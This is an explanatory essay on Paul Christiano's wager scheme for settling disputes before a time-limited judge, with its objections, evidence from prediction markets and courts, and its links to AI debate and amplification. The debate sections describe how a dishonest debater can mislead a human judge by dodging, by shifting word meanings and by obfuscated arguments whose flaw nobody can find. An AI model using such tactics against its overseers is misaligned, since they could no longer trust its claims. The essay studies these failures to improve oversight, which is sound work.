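# Christiano's "Of arguments and wagers": settling disputes by betting on a judge

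## How the betting scheme works, step by step

Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Of arguments and wagers* proposes a way for a person with little time to settle disputes between people who know more than she does. They bet on what she would conclude after hearing their arguments, and she listens only where their bets show that they still disagree about her verdict. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reposted the essay on 10 January 2020 and commented that he still found the scheme very interesting.

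In the essay's opening example, two disputants, Alice and Bob, try to persuade a judge, Judy. Alice argues that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, and Bob argues the opposite. If Judy had their background knowledge and were willing to think about the question for as long as they have, she could hear all the arguments and decide for herself. Usually she has much less time, and she may not understand the relevant considerations. She would like to know what she would have concluded after a full hearing without having to hold one.

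The exotic application Christiano had in mind was handing decisions over to very intelligent machines. The disputants are machines and the judge is their human overseer, whose time is scarce while machine time is plentiful. In a companion proposal, Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, he imagines ten programs of which only one or two are likely to be helpful. Any of them can challenge an action that another proposes, and wagers of this kind direct his attention to the real disagreements. A blog post titled *Recent AI safety work* lists both proposals among ideas for getting useful work out of self-interested agents, and adds that they "have a ways to go". The mechanism doesn't require machines, though, and it is easier to illustrate with people.

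### A single wager

Suppose first that Judy could evaluate the arguments if she spent long enough on them. To save time, she offers each disputant a bet in which they get $100 if they win the argument and pay $100 if they lose. Anyone who expects to win should be happy to accept. If either disputant refuses, Judy can declare the case settled without hearing the arguments. If both accept, she listens to them, and the one she agrees with wins both the argument and the bet. The bets are about what Judy will believe, so the truth about the minimum wage affects them only to the extent that it would affect her.

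From an even bet, Judy learns only whether each side thinks its chances are better than half. She can learn more from bets at other odds. A person who bets on herself at 2:1 risks two dollars to win one. She breaks even if she wins two times in three, so she should take the bet only if she thinks her chance is at least that high. Suppose Alice will back herself at odds up to 4:1 and no further, and Bob will take the other side at 4:1 but at nothing worse. Neither wants to bet more at those odds, so they are the market-clearing odds, and Judy can read them as an 80% chance that she would side with Alice after a hearing. She may well decide that 80% is high enough to act on.

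Suppose both are confident enough to bet at 2:1, meaning each claims a 2/3 chance of winning. They can't both be right, so Judy can profit by betting with both.

Christiano describes this profit in words only, but the algebra is short. It helps to write a bet in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses, as a contract that pays a stake S if some statement turns out true and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the statement a probability q should regard qS as a fair price. Let Alice put her chance of winning at a, and let Bob put his at b. Judy sells Alice a contract that pays S if Alice wins, and sells Bob one that pays S if Bob wins. She collects aS + bS. Exactly one of them wins, so she pays out S once, and she keeps

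(a + b − 1)S

whichever way she decides. With a = b = 2/3 and S = 90, each disputant pays 60, Judy takes in 120, hands 90 to the winner and keeps 30. That sure profit is the arbitrage gap. (It is strictly a ceiling, since at a price of exactly aS Alice expects to gain nothing and might want a small discount before she signs.) Because the profit is the same for either verdict, the money gives Judy no reason to favor one side.

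A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one party a loss. Philosophers normally use the idea against a single person with inconsistent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's shorter supplement on the subject gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation, and so pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Judy's arithmetic is the same, but Alice and Bob can each be consistent (Alice gives herself a 2/3 chance and Bob 1/3, and Bob does the reverse) and still lose money as a pair.

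### Raising the stakes until something gives

At very small stakes there will always be a gap, and it means little, because both disputants want to persuade Judy and will pay something for the chance. Christiano's example is that Alice would probably risk $0.10 to win $0.01, whatever she believed, if doing so helped her convince Judy. Judy keeps raising the stake because this premium matters less as the stake grows. If a hearing is worth 5 points to Alice, it inflates her apparent confidence by 0.5 when the contract pays 10, but by only 0.01 when it pays 500.

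If the disputants' odds converge until they roughly match, Judy has her probability and doesn't need to hear the argument. If the odds stay apart, the profit she could make by betting with both sides grows with the stake until it is enough to compensate her for her time. She then makes both bets, keeps the difference and hears the argument.

How far the stake must rise depends on how badly the two disagree. Put a price of 30 on Judy's time, say one unit for each minute of a half-hour hearing, and suppose the disputants are equally confident:

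| Each disputant's estimate of winning | a + b − 1 | Stake S that earns the judge 30 | Price each disputant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 33.75 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 150 | 90 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 1,500 | 765 |

Two people who are each 90% sure can get a hearing with a small stake. Two people who each think they have a very slight edge would have to put up 765 apiece, and most would rather lower their estimates by a percentage point and settle on odds without a hearing. This seems like the right way to decide which disputes Judy should spend time on, as long as both disputants can afford the risk.

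### Betting on the parts

Betting on the whole claim can, at best, spare Judy from having to hear the argument. When she does have to hear it, she may still be unable to follow it. Most of the scheme's promise comes from betting on the parts of the argument in the same way.

Alice and Bob will rely on subclaims, which are intermediate claims or summaries of particular evidence. Alice might submit a short report on what Judy should infer from a study of the minimum wage, and Bob might answer that the study's analysis is so problematic that everyone should ignore it. In Christiano's scheme, anyone can make a claim at any time, and the opponent can offer a counterclaim that he thinks represents the evidence better. This starts a smaller argument about which version is better, and Alice and Bob bet on how Judy would decide it. If the odds clear at 9:1 in Bob's favor, Judy learns that she would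 very probably have sided with him about the study, and she can use that in the main argument without reading the study. If the odds don't clear, she collects the arbitrage gap and hears the smaller argument.

The subclaims may themselves be too complicated for Judy to evaluate, in which case she applies the same procedure to them. This lets her arbitrate a dispute too large for her to take in whole, because at each step she sees a handful of statements and the odds that she would have accepted them if she had checked. Her verdict on the main claim therefore depends on forecasts of her own opinions about the other claims.

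The judge evaluates a subclaim in context by asking which of the two versions would be the more helpful summary within the original argument. This can be a plain question of fact or a messier judgment call. Alice and Bob could have a separate argument about which wording better captures the nuances of the situation.

The second rule is that Judy may use any facts she learned during the argument, but she must read the claim as she would have read it at the beginning. Suppose Bob says that the ellipsoid algorithm, a method for solving certain optimization problems, is "efficient", and Alice disputes it. To a computer scientist, the word may mean merely that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, even if the algorithm is slow in practice. Bob cannot win by explaining this afterwards unless Judy would have understood the word that way at the start. Without this rule,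 a disputant could mislead Judy and then, when challenged, claim he meant the word in a technical sense. The rule is especially important because Judy will never examine most of the claims she reads, so she will take away only their ordinary meaning.

### Paying in minutes

A long argument may involve many bets, which are awkward to make in dollars, so Christiano uses attention points instead. These represent Judy's time thinking about the argument, perhaps one point per minute. At the start, Judy hands out as many points as the minutes she is willing to spend on the issue. She treats an arbitrage gap as large enough when the profit in points exceeds the minutes the hearing will take. A disputant who runs out of points can't make more claims or take up more of her time.

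This limits the total time Judy spends on hearings. A hearing that takes t minutes goes ahead only if she collects at least t points from the disputants, and their bets with each other move points around without creating any. So if Judy issues M points in total, she can collect at most M points and spend at most M minutes listening over the whole argument. This limit holds only if she retires the points she collects and correctly estimates how long hearings take. If she expects a hearing to take ten minutes and it takes forty, the limit is off by thirty minutes. The limit also excludes the time she spends reading the claims and their odds, for which she receives no points. In an argument with thousands of subclaims, that reading could take longer than the hearings.

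Using points also creates a new problem because luck affects who runs out of them. An honest, well-informed disputant who makes many bets will lose some, and a bad run early on could leave her with no points left to bet. Christiano therefore proposes keeping each stake small. If there are N comparable claims to bet on, the stake on each should be no more than about 1/√N of the total pool.

The square root arises because random gains and losses partly cancel. Fowler's *The One-Dimensional Random Walk* describes the standard case, in which a walker flips a coin before each pace and steps forward on heads and back on tails. After N paces, the typical (root mean square) distance from the start is √N paces. After 100 paces, the walker has a better than 70% chance of being within 10 paces of the start and a chance well below 5% of being more than 20 away. If each pace is instead an even bet of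 10 points, 100 bets will typically leave a disputant about 100 points up or down. Christiano's rule therefore calls for a pool of about 100 points for 100 claims at 10 points each, although the stakes add up to 1,000.

A disputant needs at least 100 points, and preferably more. Someone who starts with 100 points and makes 100 even bets of 10 points each has roughly a 32% chance of hitting zero at some point, so many honest people would be silenced by bad luck. Starting with 200 points lowers that chance to below 5%.

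The scheme saves time because the pool holds only 100 points while 1,000 are at stake. Christiano equates the total stake with the time it would have taken to evaluate every claim, so a pool of 100 minutes replaces 1,000 minutes of hearings. This tenfold saving requires both disputants to be certain of winning, because only then does a stake of 10 points cover a ten-minute hearing under the profit formula. If each puts their chance of winning at 0.6, the stake has to be 50, the rule then requires a pool of about 500, and the saving on the same 1,000 minutes drops to twofold. In general, the factor is √N × (a + b − 1), so it grows with the number of claims and shrinks as the disagreements get milder.

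Christiano expects recursion to do much better than this. His intuition, which he does not prove, is that if each claim rests on its own recursive argument, the gap between the time spent and the time represented can grow exponentially. For example, a tenfold saving at each of three levels would compound to a thousandfold saving.

### Talking it out

Going to the judge is expensive for the disputants. In the earlier example, the two disputants each think they have a 60% chance, and the contract pays 150 points. They hand over 180 points between them and one of them gets 150 back, so together they are certain to lose 30. They would be better off as a pair if they could resolve the disagreement for less than that. They could do more research, consult an expert, talk to Judy's friends, or pay Judy a few points for her opinion on one key issue. They can then adjust their odds to reflect what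 they learned, and the new odds may clear.

Christiano calls this talking it out. Since the surplus from a disagreement goes to Judy, each disputant is happy for either of them to become better informed. This is rather unusual for an adversarial procedure, since neither side in a courtroom or televised debate gains much by quietly correcting the other's mistakes. Here both disputants have a reason to share what they know about how Judy would decide, and the disputes that reach her should mostly be those that nobody could resolve more easily another way.

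### Counting trees

Christiano's worked example is a dispute over how many trees are in North America. Alice and Bob are both experts on the subject, and Judy knows nothing about it.

In the easy version, both experts know all the facts and one of them wants to mislead Judy. They first split the total number of trees into figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If the liar's total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and the honest expert challenges that one. The liar shouldn't be willing to bet much on it. If he does bet, they split the disputed figure again, into the trees east and west of the Mississippi, and keep splitting until they disagree about the number of trees on one hill, which Judy can settle without any expertise.

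The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometers, and halving that area 25 times leaves less than one square kilometer. Judy, or the experts on her behalf, would therefore follow about 25 successive disagreements to reach the hill, while a full count would mean checking millions of hills. The liar knows at the first step that he will lose at the last one, so Christiano expects the truth to prevail quickly, mostly without anyone visiting a hill.

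Real experts have different information and sincerely disagree. They also probably wouldn't divide the problem by geography. Christiano suggests they might instead combine the best guesses that different methods produce, or rough counts of each type of tree on each type of land. If they can reach a rational consensus on some estimate, Judy uses it. If they can't, the procedure runs as before, except that Alice now thinks she is very likely to win the argument over a given figure, whereas in the easy version she was certain.

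Tree counts suit the scheme unusually well. The counts for the parts add up to the total, so an error in the total must show up in some part, and anyone can check the smallest parts by going and looking. The minimum wage question has none of these properties as clearly, and Christiano offers no worked example of a question like it.

### What Christiano left open

Christiano says his proposal leaves many details underspecified. The main one is how Judy estimates the length of a hearing, since both the decision to step in and the cap on her time depend on that estimate. He suggests that she could simply guess, or that Alice and Bob could bet on how long she will take to reach a conclusion or on whether she will agree with one of them after a given amount of effort. He doesn't know which would work best. He thinks the estimate should probably exclude the time for sub-arguments, since Judy collects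 separately for each of those. He also notes that the arguments need not form a tree, so presumably one subclaim could support several others.

Christiano also doesn't specify what happens to the points Judy collects, or whether any points change hands when the odds on a subclaim clear but she never rules on it. The second omission matters because the 1/√N rule assumes a long series of wins and losses, and a bet on Judy's verdict has no obvious winner if she gives no verdict.

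Christiano expected the scheme to work best for people who often argue about similar topics. He also thought it was simple enough to implement, and hoped people would eventually see "how it works and why it fails".

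## What the incentives require: objections and replies

The wager scheme is useful only if the odds are a fair forecast of what Judy would conclude after a hearing. When Christiano reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong in 2020, two readers, cousin_it and lionhearted, gave reasons to doubt that they would be. Nobody has run the full scheme, so the evidence on their objections comes from courts and prediction markets, the existing institutions most like it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a later outcome, so the prices serve as forecasts.

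### Who can afford to bet

cousin_it thought the odds "won't reflect the probability of anything", because they depend so much on whether Alice or Bob is richer and therefore more willing to take risks.

A theorem close to this appears in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012). The paper studies traders who follow the Kelly rule, which means betting to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. In such a market, the clearing price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose Alice thinks she has an 80% chance of persuading Judy, and Bob thinks she has a 40% chance. With equal budgets, the clearing price is 60%. It rises to 76% if Alice holds nine tenths of the points and falls to 44% if Bob does, though nobody's opinion has changed.

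Those are the odds if Judy never steps in. Whether she steps in also depends on the budgets, because a cautious bettor pays less per point of stake as the stake grows. The last two columns below apply the Kelly rule to an all-or-nothing contract of the size that suits Judy best.

| Points held by Alice and Bob | Odds that Alice wins, if the bets clear | Most that Judy can collect on one claim | Total points needed to earn a 30-minute hearing |
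|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 60% | 16.5 | about 360 |
| 180 and 20 | 76% | 5.9 | about 1,000 |
| 20 and 180 | 44% | 5.3 | about 1,100 |

Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the disputants will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. That threshold seems too low, since two people who each feel 60% sure must each stake three times that much. His fallback is better. If nobody will risk enough, Judy can hand out a budget of minutes, and the scheme should work as long as the budget is large relative to the disagreement. She can also distribute the minutes equally, which she can't do with dollars. But she must issue about 360 points to make one half-hour hearing worthwhile, and those points are a claim on up to six hours of her time.

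Equal budgets won't stay equal, but that may be a good thing. In the Kelly market, a trader's wealth after each bet is multiplied by the probability she gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. If Alice and Bob start with 100 points each and Alice wins, she then has 133 and Bob has 67. Wealth flows to whoever forecasts better, and Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market's total error (measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) never exceeds the best trader's by more than a constant. For two traders who start with equal wealth, the constant is ln 2, about 0.69, however long the series of bets runs. But the proof assumes that every bet pays out and that traders are too small to move the price. Judy rules on only a few claims, and two disputants are clearly large enough to move the price.

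### When both experts prefer the same wrong answer

cousin_it's other worry was collusion. On a yes/no question with one disputant on each side, someone always has a reason to expose a lie. A count of the trees in North America has an enormous number of possible answers and only two experts. If both sell timber and would like the figure to be high, neither challenges it, nobody bets, and Judy sees what looks like a consensus.

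The bets give neither expert much reason to depart from their shared position. If Alice challenges the inflated figure, Bob declines to back it because he knows he would lose, so she corrects the figure but earns hardly any points. The motive to correct errors therefore has to come from outside the scheme, as Christiano conceded. He wrote that the scheme works if one of the experts advocates for the truth, and that in general he is counting on some experts to argue for the truth because it is the truth.

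Economists found a similar condition in the 1980s. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition among interested parties reveals all the relevant information when the parties can supply only verifiable facts. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of their results, all of it is revealed if, for each possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. Two opponents can meet this condition when there are two possible answers, but almost certainly not when there are a million. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or ill informed, and Judy is ill informed by design.

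lionhearted suggested opening the betting to anyone whose confidence in a claim differs, which would turn the arrangement into something more like a market. That would help against collusion, because the two timber merchants would have to fool every outsider who knows about forests. But each outsider needs points to bet with, and Judy pays for those points in exposure to more hearings.

### Learning from the other side's offer

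lionhearted also tried to work out what odds he would accept on a claim he was 99% sure of, and decided he wouldn't lay even 80:1. On paper that is a good bet. Someone who risks 80 to win 1 and wins 99 times in 100 gains 0.19 per bet on average. The trouble is that the opponent, who has presumably thought about it too, is willing to take the other side. lionhearted reckoned that this alone put the chance of a mistake above 1 in 50. At 98% confidence, the same bet loses 0.62 on average.

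Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, turned this intuition into a theorem. If two people start from the same prior beliefs, and each knows what sort of private information the other might have, then discussing whether to accept a proposed bet reveals enough to make the bet unacceptable. Perfectly rational disputants of this kind would never leave Judy an arbitrage gap, so she would never hear an argument.

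Deferring to each other usually makes the bettors' odds more accurate. If Alice and Bob each move toward the other's view, the odds they settle on combine what both of them know, and Judy gets those odds without holding a hearing. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports-prediction contest in which the plain average of the entries outperformed 99.7% of the entrants.

It goes wrong when one side defers more than the other. In the same Kelly model, a trader who partly defers to the market price has less influence on it, just as if she were poorer. If Alice and Bob have equal budgets as before, but Alice refuses to budge and Bob gives his own view only a quarter of the weight, the odds clear at 72% instead of 60%. Judy can equalize their budgets, but it's hard to see how she could correct for a difference in how much they defer.

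Ordinary caution causes a different problem. Suppose both disputants think Alice has a 99% chance of winning, but each wants a safety margin before betting. Alice backs herself up to 49:1, and Bob takes the other side only at 199:1 or better. Judy learns that the chance is between 98% and 99.5%, which is precise enough for one claim. But if the main claim needs fifty independent subclaims like this, its range is 36% to 78%.

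### Paying to be believed

Christiano proposes raising the stake to deter disputants from betting against their own beliefs to persuade Judy. If Alice pushes the odds 20 percentage points above what she believes, she overpays by 0.2 points for every point the contract pays. If the push is worth 50 points to her, it stops being worthwhile once the contract pays more than 250, and Bob gains by taking the other side.

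This calculation assumes that the bet pays out. If bets are void on claims Judy never hears, bluffing on those claims costs nothing. In that case, if she hears one claim in ten, the stake has to reach 2,500 to deter the same bluff, unless she also checks some settled claims at random.

The scheme also assumes that Alice minds losing points. Attention points are useful only for influencing Judy, so a disputant who cares only about the verdict should be willing to spend her last points on the last claim, whether or not she believes it. Letting points carry over to later arguments would reduce this problem, which is another reason to expect the scheme to suit people who argue with each other often.

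Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, tested manipulators of this single-minded kind in a laboratory. Eight traders bet on whether an event was "Black" or "White", each with a private clue that was right two times in three, while forecasters watched the market and invested based on what they inferred from it. The manipulators knew the true answer, and the experimenters paid them only for the money that forecasters put on the wrong one. Earlier experiments, in which manipulators bore their own trading losses, had found little effect. These manipulators could destroy the market's ability to pool information, and they misled the forecasters. The study ran only one session per treatment and was deliberately designed to favor the manipulators, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it would. Encouragingly for Judy, the manipulators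 mainly distorted completed trades, and the outstanding offers to buy and sell stayed informative. She might do well to look at what each disputant is still offering, as well as at their last bet.

A well-known argument is that manipulators improve a market. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, modeled traders who don't know which price the manipulator is aiming for. They found that this uncertainty can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the returns to informed trading. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* makes the same case informally, on the condition that almost anyone can participate. A bet between two disputants doesn't meet that condition. If Alice overpays, only Bob can punish her, and only until he runs out of points.

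Field evidence suggests that the number of bettors matters a good deal. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on the platform Manifold, pushing some prices up by 5 percentage points and others down by 5, and leaving a control group alone. The 10-point gap between the first two groups shrank to 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. In the first week, prices recovered from 33% of the push in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the rest. Every market in the sample had at least ten traders.

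Bluffing also works better when others defer, as lionhearted recommends. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the more traders adjust their beliefs toward the market price, the longer the effect of a manipulation lasts, and if they adopt the price completely, it never fades. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a rich trader with a biased view and got a similar result. The trader moved the price in proportion to its share of the money, and the distortion lasted longer when others followed the herd or learned slowly. So a bluffing Alice would want to face a modest, polite Bob. Bluffing is harder in these markets, where outside events eventually settle the question, than in a scheme where most bets never reach a ruling.

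### Which disputes reach the judge

If all of this works and the odds on clear disputes settle quickly, Judy will hear only the remaining disputes, which may not be worth hearing.

Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *The Judging Game*, study this problem in courts. In their model a plaintiff and a defendant dispute an amount v, and going to court costs each of them c. The plaintiff thinks he will win with probability p, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at d. They go to court only if the plaintiff expects to gain more than the defendant expects to lose, that is, if pv − c > dv + c, or

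(p − d)v > 2c

The defendant's estimate of his own chance of winning is 1 − d, so p − d equals a + b − 1 in the wager scheme. The rule for going to court is therefore Christiano's arbitrage rule, with legal costs in place of Judy's fee.

In an easy case, one side's arguments are clearly stronger, so both sides foresee the ruling and settle. In a hard case, the arguments balance, and a judge who studies them ends up believing what she did at the start. Such a case reaches court only when one side thinks the judge already leans its way and the other side doesn't share that view. She then rules according to her leaning, or at random if she has none. Sandroni told Kellogg Insight for *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) that in a very balanced case "any tiny bias will push the scale".

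A judge who notices this has no reason to study the arguments. But once people learn that she doesn't, those with hopeless cases start going to court, she makes avoidable mistakes, and she has a reason to study again. Katz and Sandroni find that the two pressures balance when she examines the merits with probability 1 − 4c/v, where c is each side's cost of going to court and v is the amount in dispute. If c is 5% of v, she examines the merits 80% of the time. The effort she needs to study a case doesn't appear in the formula. When studying takes less effort, the parties settle more of the easy cases, which cancels the effect on how often she studies.

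Although the disputants pay for Judy's time, this probably doesn't make her much different, since she keeps the same profit however little she reads. In the attention-point version, she doesn't receive anything she can spend.

She has two better protections. First, she wants the answer for her own use, so a careless ruling hurts her directly, as it wouldn't hurt a judge deciding other people's disputes. Second, the disputes that reach her may not be close. In the court model, both sides know all the arguments and disagree only about the judge's leanings. But Alice might have seen a forest survey that Bob hasn't, or Bob might be overconfident, and then a hearing could settle the matter decisively. Talking should resolve many of these disputes before they reach her, though, and the better it works, the more the remaining disputes will resemble those in the model.

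The judge's diligence affects far more than the few claims she hears, because every settled bet is a forecast of what she would decide. If Alice and Bob come to think that she skims, they will base all their odds on what she would decide after skimming.

### Odds on a biased judge

The disputants bet on Judy's verdict, so they price in any bias that they both foresee. Suppose the evidence on the minimum wage favors Bob, but both disputants know that Judy would side with Alice nine times in ten because she likes the policy. The odds settle at 9:1 for Alice, which leaves no arbitrage gap and therefore no hearing. Judy sees two experts who agree on 90%, and she could easily take this for expert support even though the figure reflects her own prejudice.

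The court model gives the same result. Parties who agree about a bias settle on terms that include it, so it leads to a trial only when they disagree about it. Betting on subclaims may worsen the problem, since the same bias can enter the odds on each study and summary, which Judy then combines as if they were independent evidence.

Repeated betting won't fix this either. It shifts wealth toward whoever best predicts the event that settles the bets, which here is Judy's opinion. An expert on Judy will gradually take points from an expert on the minimum wage, who will eventually run out if she keeps betting on true claims that Judy would reject.

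Christiano could fairly answer that he promised Judy only what she would have concluded for herself. The odds are supposed to forecast her view after a full hearing, so they should reflect only the bias that a good argument would not have removed. The scheme still reproduces the judge's errors, so it is worth using only if her considered verdicts tend toward the truth. They might not, either because she is biased or because an argument is obfuscated, meaning that both sides know it has a flaw but neither can find it, so neither knows which step to bet against.

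## What the theory of AI debate and amplification adds

Four years after the essay, Christiano co-wrote two proposals, amplification and debate, for training AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Like the wager scheme, both break a large question into subclaims so that a person only has to examine small pieces. Researchers have since proved theorems about these proposals and found a kind of bad argument that defeats them. None of the theorems is about wagers, but much of the reasoning also applies to the wager scheme.

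### Who answers, who checks and what is at stake

Amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives a person AI assistants. If someone asks her how many trees are in North America, she asks one assistant about Canada, another about the United States and another about Mexico, and adds up the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the answer she reached this way, and copies of it become her assistants for harder questions. If an assistant gives her the wrong number for Canada, nobody has a reason to tell her.

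*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without covering everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather. If both sides argue well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was best.

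All of this depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. But they prove that in an idealized case, where the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle only questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

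One of their examples, counting primes, works like Christiano's tree count. Alice says how many primes are below some number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Bob says which half she has wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, this takes about 40 rounds.

| | Who answers the subclaims | Which ones the judge examines | What the parties stake |
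|---|---|---|---|
| Wager scheme | Both disputants, through the odds they accept | Those on which the odds stay apart | Points or money on each claim |
| Amplification | AI assistants | None at the time (training covers a sample) | Nothing |
| Debate | The two debaters | Those on one line of argument | The whole debate |

AI debate can also use forecasts of the judge. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the human judge's verdict, so that most debates need no human. These forecasts come from a model with no stake in who wins, whereas Christiano's come from the disputants themselves.

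### Conceding an objection or staking the debate on it

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a version of debate that a team at OpenAI tested with people in 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of the argument.

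The team therefore introduced rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and raise objections to the other's. A debater can either challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of their own argument. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. In the team's example, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the other objects that there are eight. They then dispute whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and finally whether there are two or one between 5 and 10, which the judge can settle by looking at five numbers.

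Challenging an objection is therefore a bet with a fixed and very large stake. The rules also make the absence of a bet informative. If the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume that she would more likely than not have accepted each one after hearing it debated. Judy makes the same kind of inference from the market-clearing odds on a claim she hasn't examined.

The team was fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of winning the debate, and conceding a minor objection would lower that to 85%. If she challenges the objection, the outcome of the whole debate may depend on it, so she should do so only if she is more than 85% sure of beating it. At 80% she concedes, and the judge wrongly infers that the objection was probably sound. The wager scheme handles this better because its stakes are adjustable. Alice could bet at 4:1 that she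 would beat that one objection, and Judy would learn that it had about a one in five chance of being sound.

The physics debates also cast some doubt on Christiano's remedy for ambiguous wording, which is that Judy must read a claim as she would have read it at the beginning. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. "The iceberg" meant only the ice in one step and the ice plus the air in another. Briefly pointing this out to the judge didn't work reliably. The team's solution was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. That copy couldn't know which meaning would be convenient later. This is practical with AI systems, but human debaters can only approximate it.

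### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, but neither side can find the flaw in an obfuscated one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the problem of factoring a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice nevertheless argues that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual factor.

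Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked and makes the same claims about the smaller ranges. If there is exactly one factor to find and each range splits in two, there is about one chance in a million that Bob's range still contains the factor after 20 rounds.

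This also happens by accident. Barnes and colleagues report a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther, in which Barnes played both sides. She was confident that the pipes squirt equally far without friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

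The same thing can happen with wagers. In an example made up for this report, Alice's conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims being true, and exactly one is false. Both disputants know this, but neither knows which one. They each give every subclaim a 90% chance of surviving a hearing, so the odds clear at 9:1 on all ten, and Judy sees no arbitrage gap. If she treats the subclaims as independent, she puts the chance that they all hold at 0.9^10, or about 35%, when the real chance is zero. Dividing the argument more finely doesn't help, since a hundred subclaims at 99% each would give her 37%.

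Bob can't profit by betting against the subclaims, either. At 9:1, a contract that pays one point if a subclaim is false costs 0.1 points. Ten of them cost one point, and he gets exactly one point back even if Judy examines everything.

Whether the odds on the main claim are any better depends on what Judy would do in a hearing. If she would check all ten subclaims, both disputants know that Alice's argument would fail, and the odds should reflect this immediately. But the scheme is meant to avoid checking everything. If Judy would only read the ten subclaims with their odds, Alice has a real chance of winning.

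Bob's best option is probably to bet that at least one of the ten subclaims is false. Christiano's rules allow this, but Bob then has to persuade Judy without naming the false subclaim. In the factoring case he can explain the test, and in the pipe case he can point to the perpetual motion machine. But an expert may distrust an argument because of intuition built up over many cases, which he may be unable to convey to Judy.

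### Paying for errors in the prices

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address obfuscated arguments by changing who has to find the error. In their version of debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns an amount proportional to the error in his estimate if she is right about the direction, and loses that amount if she is wrong. Bob gains whatever she loses.

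In each round before the last, Alice breaks the chosen subclaim into smaller ones and Bob prices them. Since there is no verdict yet, the payment depends on whether his new prices agree with his old one. If he priced a subclaim at 0.3, Alice said this was too low, and his prices for its parts imply 0.7, she earns 0.4 times a weight for that round. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's new prices.

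Bob assigns each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and bets that this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she breaks even on average. Bob can also assign probabilities to combinations of subclaims. He can state that exactly one of the ten is false, which makes the probability of Alice's conclusion 0 instead of 35%. Judy's mistake was to calculate the combined probability from the separate ones, so the wager scheme would probably need bets on combinations too.

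#### When small doubts add up

Bob can use the same method dishonestly against a true argument. Even if all ten subclaims are true, he can say that one is false and that he doesn't know which. He then denies a true conclusion entirely, but his probability for any subclaim Alice picks is off by only 0.1.

For this reason, the guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. If there are six studies, four are favorable, and Bob has to discredit one of those to deny the majority, since that leaves three against three. If he says it could be any of the four, he lowers the price of each by a quarter and the price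 of the conclusion from 1 to 0. The conclusion's price falls four times as far, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10.

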